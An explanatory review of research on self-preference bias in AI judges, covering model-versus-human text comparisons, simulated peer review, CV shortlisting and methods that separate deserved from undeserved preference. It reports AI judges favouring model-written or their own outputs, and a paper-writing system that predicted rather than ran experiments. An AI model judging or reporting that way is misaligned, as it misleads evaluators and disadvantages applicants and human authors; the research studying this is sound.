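The five judges came from four developers (OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba), yet they agreed closely about products. Żatuchin reports that they chose GPT-4's descriptions in 77% to 95% of trials, depending on the judge, and GPT-3.5's in 55% to 76%, so every judge chose GPT-4's text more often than any judge chose GPT-3.5's. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question.

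An own-model premium can't explain this pattern, because four of the five judges didn't write GPT-4's descriptions. A family premium can't either, because three of the five don't come from OpenAI. That leaves something about the text that all five judges favor. Żatuchin, whose permutation test detected no own-model premium in these data, calls it a shared taste.

The judges' shared preferences may partly reflect the quality of the text. Like the judges, people chose GPT-4's versions more often than GPT-3.5's in all three tasks, but by smaller margins. People's margins were 7 points for products, 12 for abstracts and 1 for films, compared with 23, 18 and 14 for the judges. The judges also preferred both models' product descriptions to the sellers'.

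The five judges' agreement is weaker evidence than five independent verdicts would be. Models from different developers may be related through their training, so the judges may have acquired the preference from a common source. If so, a sixth model trained in the same way would add little evidence.

Not every judge shows a preference for model-written text. In the 2024 version, Qwen 1.5 4B, the smallest judge in the results, chose model-written product descriptions in 52% to 56% of trials and model-written abstracts in 50% to 52%. It chose the first product about 68% of the time, so position bias may have hidden some preference. Llama 3 8B, twice the size, chose GPT-4's product descriptions in about 85% of trials.

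### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on much longer texts by simulating a conference in which models both wrote and reviewed papers. For each of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas for a paper on the same keywords and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text.

DeepSeek-R1 also played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper out of ten, read a simulated rebuttal and scored it again, and an area chair added a seventh score. Papers with an average of 6 or more counted as accepted. On 100 real submissions, this system matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.50.

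The model-written papers won 66% of the comparisons with human papers on the same keywords, lost 26% and tied the rest. The system accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Their average scores were closer, at 6.21 for the model-written papers and 5.94 for the human ones, but those averages lie on either side of the threshold, so the gap had a large effect on acceptance.

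The main reviewer and the models that wrote the papers all came from DeepSeek, so a preference for text from the same family could produce the same result. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the reviews on three of the ten topics with other judges. GPT-4o gave the model-written papers an average of 6.17 and the human papers 5.99, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave them 6.21 and 5.86. Judges from all three developers scored the model-written papers higher on average, which fits a general preference for model-written text.

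However, a serious problem with the content is that the writing system predicted its results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long. It could therefore report findings that supported its ideas, and a reviewer who took them at face value could reasonably be impressed.

A small check with human readers suggests that content alone doesn't explain the AI reviewer's scores. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, compared 15 pairs of papers, with two people reading each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the model's in 10, even though the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin. But the researchers had picked the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, where the AI reviewer was most likely to have been too generous to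 the model's paper, so any second reader would probably have been less enthusiastic about it.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the prose but keeping the content as close to constant as possible. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the original gap between human-written and model-written papers. Polishing can make a paper clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved.

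### Generous reviewers can look like biased ones

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, the largest study of real reviews, suggests the opposite. Researchers at Cornell University examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written and classed a text as model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

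LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 appeared to favour LLM-assisted papers, but the effect shrank when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. On a ten-point scale, assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points was almost unchanged when the researchers allowed for research area. Among 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, it was 0.096 points (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers alone, a regression estimated it at 0.134 points, with a 95% interval from −0.120 to 0.387.

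The researchers attribute most of the original gap to the leniency towards weak papers described earlier. That leniency was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest group of papers, 6.2% of which were assisted, and disappeared for the strongest group, 2.2% of which were assisted.

They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews, with no person moderating the score. On a sample from ICLR 2025, GPT-4o's scores exceeded human reviewers' scores by 0.625 points more for assisted papers than for other papers. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which could explain the whole gap. Human reviewers gave assisted papers an average of 4.15 and other papers 5.12, so a reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those averages by 2.35 and 1.38 points and appear to favor assisted papers by almost a full point. The gap was between −0.038 and 0.025 points for accepted ICLR papers and for papers from the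 other two conferences, most of which had been accepted.

This leniency is common, but its degree varies by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that models give higher ratings than human reviewers. Phrases such as "highly recommend" appeared in 94% of reviews by a Llama model, 42% by a Qwen model and 32% by a GPT model (50 reviews each), compared with 23% of 192 human reviews.

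Leniency toward weak papers can't easily account for Li and colleagues' results, though. It narrows the gap between weak and strong papers but doesn't rank the weak ones higher, so if the human papers were better, leniency alone would have produced something near a tie. Li and colleagues also tested papers written entirely by models, while a paper in the Cornell data could count as assisted with only 15% of its text from a model. A preference for model prose might be too weak to detect at that level, particularly since the analysis by paper quality included only 333 assisted papers.

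### Newer judges and confident prose

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in several styles, with instructions not to change the scientific content. One pair of versions differed in how confident the writing sounded, and another in whether it resembled native or non-native English.

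Confident wording had a strong and consistent effect on the reviewers' assessments. Native-sounding English had a much smaller effect, which varied from model to model. The low-confidence versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the high-confidence versions. The reviewers may therefore have penalized unusually heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence. Heavy hedging can also weaken a claim slightly, which would make a lower score partly reasonable.

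The experiment shows that newer judges from several developers still respond to the same feature of style, but it doesn't compare human text with model text, because Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions. In a related result, Li and colleagues found that human papers scored lower the more often their abstracts used words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation". The model-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many of these words they contained, and scored higher when they contained more.

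## Does a model favour its own text over other models' text?

The five judges in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues shared a taste for model-written text, but each could also have given its own text a little extra. Żatuchin looked for that extra support in the 21,828 valid trials, using a separate judge-by-author matrix for each task. The shares below are for choices of model-written text over a person's, and the premium is the gap between the first two columns:

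| Task | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Own-model premium | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 |

A premium of 0.01 is one percentage point. Every interval includes zero, so none of the three tasks gives clear evidence that judges favour their own text over other models' text.

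A simpler count gives the same impression. The author chose its own text more often than any of the other four judges did in only 4 of the 15 combinations of author and task. If authorship made no difference, we would expect 3.

The analysis is a preprint by a single author, who declares a business interest in the question. But anyone can recalculate its figures from public counts, and the figures hardly change when Żatuchin uses other stored runs of the same cells.

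### How large a premium could the experiment have missed?

Żatuchin estimates that the three matrices together had a 97% chance of revealing a premium of 0.05, and an 80% chance of revealing one of 0.034. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against a premium of 0.03 or less. Even a premium near the limit of detection would be small compared with the shared preference. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the judges' shares were 41 to 59 points above the human assistants'.

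The 97% figure assumes that all three tasks have the same premium. If judges favoured their own text by 0.054 on films and not at all on products or abstracts, the combined premium would be 0.018, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The film matrix alone had only a 42% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05.

Averaging over judges causes a similar problem. If one of the five models favoured its own text by 10 points and the other four were neutral, the average premium would be only 2 points. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence against a large premium shared by all five models, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

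Position bias could also have hidden a premium for own text. In the 27 runs that record which text came first, judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. Removing the comparisons that position decided changed a cell by 14.5 points on average and by as much as 42 points. In the four rows where Żatuchin could compare a judge's own text with other text, position decided 42% of the comparisons involving the judge's own text and 41% of the rest. Removing those comparisons changed the average gap between own and other text from −2.6 points to −2.5.

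Those averages are reassuring, but they come from only three judges and include the large, opposite shifts for Llama and Mixtral described earlier. Żatuchin also repeated the test on the full matrices using log-odds, which partly corrects for position bias pulling shares towards 50%. The combined premium was 0.049 log-odds (p = 0.27), or about one percentage point at a typical share of 70%.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all from 2024 or earlier. When one GPT model judged the other's text, its support averaged 2.2 points below what the equation predicts across the three tasks. Only this pair of models came from the same developer, so the result neither supports a family premium nor rules one out.

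### Why might films be different?

The film premium is the largest of the three, but it could be due to chance. If there were no premium in any task, at least one of three independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.07 or lower about 19% of the time.

The film data are also the noisiest. Beyond the variation expected from the limited number of trials, the film cells differ from the equation's predictions by about 6 points, compared with less than 3 for products and nothing measurable for abstracts. Part of this comes from GPT-3.5. Over the three runs in which its preference for GPT-4's summaries kept rising, the number of answers without a clear choice rose from 22 to 142.

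Another possible explanation is memory, though this is a conjecture that neither Laurito and colleagues nor Żatuchin tested. Films were the only task in which the author models had to write from memory. If GPT-4 recalls that a film ends with an arrest and Llama recalls an escape, each would write its own version and might later judge that version more accurate. It would then favour the plot that matches its memory, whatever the prose is like.

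Żatuchin raises the same difficulty about a matrix from retrieval research, in which a model's own text also restates what the model already treats as true. The paper contrasts that matrix with the data from Laurito and colleagues, where the human and model texts about an item are supposed to be based on the same facts. The texts meet that condition for products and abstracts but not for films.

Among film comparisons where GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own summaries 8.8 points less often than other models' summaries, which is evidence against the conjecture. A direct test would give every author model the same plot outline. If memory causes the premium, this should shrink it.

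### What do the large figures for CVs measure?

Xu and colleagues report much larger effects from their hiring experiment. They used 2,245 CVs from a CV-building website, covering 24 occupations. They removed the opening summary from each CV and asked a model to write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest. A judge then saw two summaries in random order, without the rest of the CV, and chose the stronger candidate.

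The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 3. All date from 2024 or earlier.

In the main result, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% when they compared their own summaries with people's. Self-preference here is the percentage of trials in which a judge chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the person's. A judge that chooses its own summary 91 times in 100 and the person's 9 times scores 82%, and one that splits its choices evenly scores 0%. The judges in Laurito and colleagues' study chose the model-written version in about 78% of product trials, which would be a score of about 56% on this scale.

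Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine judges favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%. Xu and colleagues then used a regression to control for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the CV. GPT-4o had the highest adjusted figure, at 82%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 79% and Qwen at 78%. Mistral 7B was at 28% and Llama 3.2 3B at 12%, while Llama 3.2 1B showed no preference. Other versions of the paper give different ranges, with 68% to 88% in an earlier manuscript and 68% to 92% in the two-page conference version.

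These controls probably don't fully account for quality. In one example from the paper, the human-written summary of a CV describes a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4-turbo's summary of the same CV mentions a degree, two languages and experience in education and healthcare. The judge was instructed to compare relevance, skills and experience without the rest of the CV, so there was a good reason to choose GPT-4-turbo's version.

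Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly in a second experiment, where they asked each model to polish the person's own summary without adding or removing information. The preference shrank, but most judges still strongly preferred the version they had polished. Converting the published regression results to the same scale gives 49% for GPT-4o, down from 82%, and 47% for Qwen, down from 78%. Llama 3.3 70B fell less, from 79% to 69%, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 72% to 64%. Some of the original effect therefore probably came from the extra information.

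The researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries. Each person compared 30 pairs, and three people judged each combination of authors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when these readers thought the human-written summary was better.

The 67% to 82% figures could reflect a preference for the judge's own text, a preference for model-written text in general, or both, because no judge compared another model's summary with a person's.

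GPT-4o's choices suggest that a general preference for model-written text explains much of its apparent preference for its own. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to people's, but it preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. If its choices are reasonably consistent, it would also choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over people's at least as often as it chose its own over people's.

### Models against models

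The comparisons between models are better evidence about an own-model premium, though only three models took part. A positive number in this table means that the judge favoured its own text:

| Judge | Other author | Before controls | After controls | Polished summaries, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28% | +12% | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +69% | +16% | +9% |
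| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% | −21% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45% | +5% | −25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +2% | −3% | +33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | +2% | +6% |

Some of the figures in the last two columns were converted from the published regression coefficients. In the main experiment, three of the six figures after controls are too close to zero to be statistically significant: both of Llama's figures, and the one for GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over Llama's.

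Xu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 has the strongest and most consistent self-preference, but comparing both models' judgements in each pair makes this less certain. After controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries by 18%, so the appeal of those summaries is enough to explain the result. The comparison with Llama is better evidence of self-preference, because DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 16% and Llama didn't share that preference.

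The polished summaries have the same problem. Llama favoured its own versions over GPT-4o's by 33%, which Xu and colleagues describe as substantial self-preference, but GPT-4o also favoured Llama's versions, by 25%. Most of Llama's apparent self-preference is therefore a preference for Llama's text that both models share.

Averaging all six comparisons removes the author effects. Each pair of models appears twice, once with each model as the judge, so if both judges favour one model's text, one figure rises and the other falls. The average is +16% before controls, meaning that judges chose their own text about 58 times in 100. It is +2% after controls, or about 51 times in 100, and +4% with polished summaries, or about 52 times in 100.

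These averages are rough because they come from three models. The controls may also hide part of a judge's real preference for its own text, since adjusting for tone removes some of that preference if the judge favours its text because of its tone. Even so, the average preference for own text is far smaller than the preference for model text over human text, with or without the controls.

When Xu and colleagues used people's choices as the measure of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. But the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was +13%, with a 95% interval from −22% to +47%.

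Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that models consistently prefer their own CVs to those written by other models, even when quality is controlled for. Their results section is more cautious, and is the better guide. There they call this preference "model-specific and generally weaker" than models' preference for their own text over human text, and report that GPT-4o favours DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

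### From choices to shortlists

Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist to estimate how the preference could affect applicants. In each run, they took five candidates from one occupation and entered each candidate twice, once with the person's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. A judge with no preference would pick, on average, two human-written summaries and two of its own.

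Averaged over the three judges, applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work. If these percentages are based on the ratio of the two groups' chances, applicants with model-written summaries would take about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are percentage-point gaps between the groups' shares, like the study's other percentages, those applicants would take about 2.5 to 3.2 places.

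The simulation has the same limitation as the comparisons behind the headline figure. Every model-written summary in a pool came from the judge itself, so we can't tell whether an applicant who used a different model would have done just as well. The model-written summaries could also draw on the whole CV, and the simulation didn't control for quality any further. The 23% to 60% is better read as the disadvantage of submitting a human-written summary to one of these judges than as the disadvantage of choosing the wrong model.

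### Do newer models favour their own text?

The strongest evidence that models favour their own text over other models' text comes from newer models. Ansari and colleagues tested eight judges, and all eight ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). If the judges were independent and each was equally likely to favour or disfavour itself, all eight would favour themselves in about one in 256 experiments.

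The size of a model's premium is limited by how highly the other judges already rank its answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, which puts them in first place almost every time, but its premium was only 0.97 positions, less than the average. The other judges already placed its answers at about position 2 on average, so the largest premium it could have had was about 1.

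Other recent results are more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of similar quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text, and three were close to neutral. On a scale where zero means no bias, LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. Two DeepSeek versions also differed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 0.226 and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 scoring 0.024.

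Nearly equal numbers of judges were biased for and against their own text, so an average over such a group could be close to zero even though most judges had a clear bias. A five-model average could miss this kind of pattern. However, the researchers calculated their uncertainty from variation between prompts. A judge can also respond to quirks of a particular author's style, which could look like a bias for or against its own text.

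*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* covers ten models from nine developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Żatuchin's summary, self-preference disappeared on three of four scoring criteria once the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares a judge's scores with a program's on tool-calling tasks, which have checkable answers and require a model to use other software. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, within the range for its ratings of four other models (−0.024 to +0.034). But this average combines four metrics. On one of them, sequence accuracy, GPT-5.4 overrated itself by 0.172 and no other model by more than 0.008. It slightly underrated its own work on the other three, which brought the average close to zero.

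The results may be mixed because some texts contain more of the writer's own judgement than others. A medical answer or a sequence of tool calls contains much more than a product description written from a supplied list of features. A model that chose a treatment or a sequence of calls when writing may also rate it as right when judging. This explanation extends the conjecture about film plots, and these experiments didn't test it. If it is correct, part of the judge's apparent preference for its own text is agreement with the content, which may be justified when the content is right.

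## How much of a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved?

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own more often. Comparing its verdicts with those of other judges can show how much of this preference is deserved, but only if those judges can tell which answer is better. Researchers have therefore tried to measure quality separately, but each method can hide some real bias.

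### Questions with a right answer

The most direct approach is to use questions whose answers a program can mark. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. It saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

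Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. To see whether these choices were justified, the researchers looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. For the strongest Qwen and Llama judges, the figure was 81% to 89% on the other two tasks.

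The result looks much worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. In these cases, Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

These findings are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose that exactly one answer is right on each of 100 questions, and that the judge wrote the right one 96 times. If it always chose its own answer, 96% of its choices would be correct, even though it had missed all four of its mistakes. The 97% therefore shows that the model's own answer was usually right, but is little evidence of whether the model can recognise when its answer is wrong.

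Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, studied a different decision, whether a model accepts a correction to its own draft. The drafts broke simple instructions, such as to write in capitals or include a certain word, and a checking program confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also decided whether to accept the edit, without having seen that conversation.

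The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and outsiders rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) is no evidence that authors defend their own drafts, but the researchers say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

The comparison also depends on how strict the outsiders were. Models from every family rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of fixes to their own drafts, while outsiders' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini's drafts to 43.6% for Llama's. A lenient author or a strict outsider would produce the same gap, so the comparison could hide a real reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault recommend having every other family judge each draft. They chose mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few of these errors,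 and they didn't test revisions of style or argument, which a model might resist more.

### Independent judges as the measure of quality

Most writing has no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a substitute. They compared these "gold" judgments with each judge's own verdicts on general instructions, German-to-English translations and questions that test truthfulness.

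Their measure, the DBG score, is the average over all questions of:

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns them into a probability of choosing that answer. If δ and b are both 0.5, the biased judge chooses its own answer with a probability of 0.73 and an unbiased one with a probability of 0.62, so the score is 0.11. In practice, researchers calculate the score as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them.

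The gold judges preferred Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Compared with the gold judges, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. An independent reference matters here because Qwen would look slightly biased if its choices were compared only with Llama's.

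The gold judges' verdicts only approximate quality. On 100 questions, they matched people's verdicts 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance given how often each group chose the stronger model's answer. If the three gold judges share a judge's preference for a certain style, the subtraction also removes that preference. This is appropriate when estimating an own-model premium, but it doesn't show that answers in that style deserved to win.

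The score can also miss real bias when the answers differ greatly in quality. With the same bias of 0.5 but a quality gap of 3, the score falls from 0.11 to about 0.02, because the better answer nearly always wins even without the bias.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the judge sees the quality gap as clearly as the gold judges do. Suppose a judge's answer is worse by 2 units, but the judge perceives a gap of only 0.5. Even without bias, it would choose its own answer with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the gold judges. The score would be 0.26, entirely because of poor judgement.

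### A judge with no bias that appears to favour itself

Hard questions make this problem worse, because a model that can't answer a question often can't mark answers to it either. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 maths problems. Only the judge solved 60 of them, and only the rival solved the other 40.

On the 60 problems it solved, the judge knows what a right answer looks like and correctly chooses its own 57 times. On the other 40, it can't tell which answer is right, so it guesses and chooses its own 20 times:

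| | Problems the judge solved (60) | Problems the judge failed (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer was right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge chose its own answer | 57 | 20 | 77 |

The judge chose its own answer 77 times, but that answer deserved to win only 60 times, so the judge appears to have a bias of 17 points. Its guesses gave it 20 undeserved wins, and its errors on the problems it had solved lost it only 3 deserved ones. The errors don't cancel because most of them fall on problems where the judge's own answer was wrong.

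We can test the judge for bias by replacing its answers to the 40 problems it failed with another model's wrong answers. If it still can't tell which answer is right and again chooses the wrong one 20 times, then who wrote the answer made no difference and the judge has no bias. If it had chosen its own wrong answers 28 times and the other model's 20 times, the extra 8 choices would be evidence of bias.

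A judge that guesses on every question, including the ones it solved, can also appear biased. It chooses its own answer half the time, so its apparent bias is 50% minus the share of questions it deserved to win. A very weak model would look strongly biased toward its own answers, and a very strong one would look biased against them.

### Testing the judge on other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this replacement test to four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by both groups led by Chen. For each question where the judge's answer lost to a rival's, they found other models whose answers had also lost to that rival. They then subtracted the judge's average support for these replacement answers from its support for its own losing answer. Most of their 16 models were from the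 Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

In its body, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. It also reports that 44% of the experiments show no bias or a negative one, and that 50% lose statistical significance. In the abstract, the 89.6% instead refers to results that remain significant, and in the plain-language summary on the conference page, it is the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

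The paper's main table best matches the wording in the body. Across its 54 combinations of judge and task, support for the judge's own losing answers averaged 39.5%, and the excess over the stand-ins averaged 2.9 points, a reduction of 93%. The excess was zero or negative in 21 combinations (39%), slightly fewer than the reported 44%, and not significantly above zero in 26 (48%).

The raw figure is how often a judge wrongly supports its own answer, and a judge that guesses would score 50% without any bias. A reduction of about 90% in that figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of a real bias disappeared. The difference in points between the judge's support for its own losing answers and for the stand-ins' is more informative. On maths, Qwen 2.5 72B supported its own losing answers 54.1% of the time and the stand-ins' about 34.1%. The remaining 20 points are a large preference for its own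 answers even after a 63% reduction, but this estimate comes from only 20 questions.

The replacement test also reverses a finding about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that smaller Qwen judges were far more biased when they compared their own answers with Llama 3.1 70B's. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest and 2.1 points for the 14B model. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same data:

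| Qwen 2.5 judge | Support for own losing answers | Support for stand-ins' losing answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge was essentially guessing. If its own answers deserved to win about 8% of the comparisons, guessing alone would give it a DBG score of about 42. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

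### Are the stand-ins a fair comparison?

The test is accurate only to the extent that the judge's answers and the stand-ins' answers match in quality. Two essays can lose to the same rival, one narrowly and the other badly. If a large judge's losing answers are better than the stand-ins' losing answers, the judge should support its own more, and the test would show an undeserved preference that isn't there. If the stand-ins' answers are better, the test would hide a real one.

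The second problem may explain the results for news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less than the stand-ins' summaries. GPT-3.5's stand-ins included Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that may have written better summaries even when it lost. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the GPT models are biased against their own writing.

Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. On the tasks with checkable answers, they also tried two stricter ways of matching stand-ins to judges. In one, they kept only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This matters because a judge whose own answer is 12 may favour any solution that reaches 12, whichever model wrote it. In the other, they used as stand-ins the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the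 judge's.

Three of the 11 judges had a clear premium when the stand-ins gave the same wrong answer:

| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two models of closest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |

The standard errors are 2 to 4 points. With stand-ins of the closest accuracy, only Qwen 2.5 72B's premium is about two standard errors above zero. Its average premium over all stand-ins is also lower here than the 16.5-point average across the three tasks in the main table, so its exact size is uncertain. Shared mistakes can't easily explain the premiums in the middle column, but a familiar style or self-recognition could.

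The researchers also measured each judge's uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when the judge supports both answers equally. On questions it had failed, a judge was about as uncertain when judging itself as when judging stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this as further evidence against self-bias. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favours, because it is the same whether the judge gives its own answer 70% support or 30%.

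*PRIMEAPE* uses a similar correction with human verdicts. It measures how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The remaining excess was positive for most pairings of judge and author, including pairings within a family. The subtraction removes errors that all judges share, but not errors that come from one judge's particular weaknesses.

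### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that a difference in quality can't explain the judge's choice. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

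Each judge saw its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders. The bias scores given earlier are the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, which had the highest score, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest, did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

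The eight positive and nine negative scores include some from models that couldn't judge reliably. The researchers gave each judge 100 pairs of answers with a quality gap of at least 2.5 points, and seven of the 20 judges chose the better answer less than 80% of the time. GLM-4.5-Air, which had a positive score, chose it only 52% of the time. Of the 13 judges that reached 80%, six had positive scores, five had negative scores and two were close to zero.

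The baseline removes less than the researchers intended. They meant it to cancel a judge's general preference for features such as length, but for each pair of other models' answers, they counted the result twice, once with each answer as the "target". If the judge consistently prefers one of the two answers, exactly one of these counts is a success. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever style it prefers, and can never exceed 50%.

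A judge that always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer in every pair. With a baseline of 50%, its bias score would be 0.5, even though it would favour an equally long answer by anyone else. A judge that likes long answers but writes short ones would have a negative score. LongCat's and Claude's scores could partly reflect how well their answers match their general preferences. To separate this effect from an own-model premium, the researchers would need to compare how other judges chose on the same pairs.

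The quality match is also approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When a stronger model and a weaker one get the same noisy score, the stronger model's answer is probably a little better. A strong judge's positive self-preference score may therefore include some deserved preference. The matching could also hide real bias if GPT-5 and Gemini share a judge's taste and overrate its answers. The judge's answers would then be matched with better answers from other models, which it would be less likely to reject.

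### How much undeserved preference remains?

The bias that remains after these corrections is largest on questions the judge got wrong, and a strong judge gets fewer questions wrong. If a judge's own answer deserves to lose 10% of its comparisons, and the judge picks it 20 percentage points too often in those cases, its overall win rate rises by only 2 points. That could still change the order of two closely matched models on a leaderboard. The bias would matter more when a judge is looking for its own mistakes, because those are the cases where it occurs.

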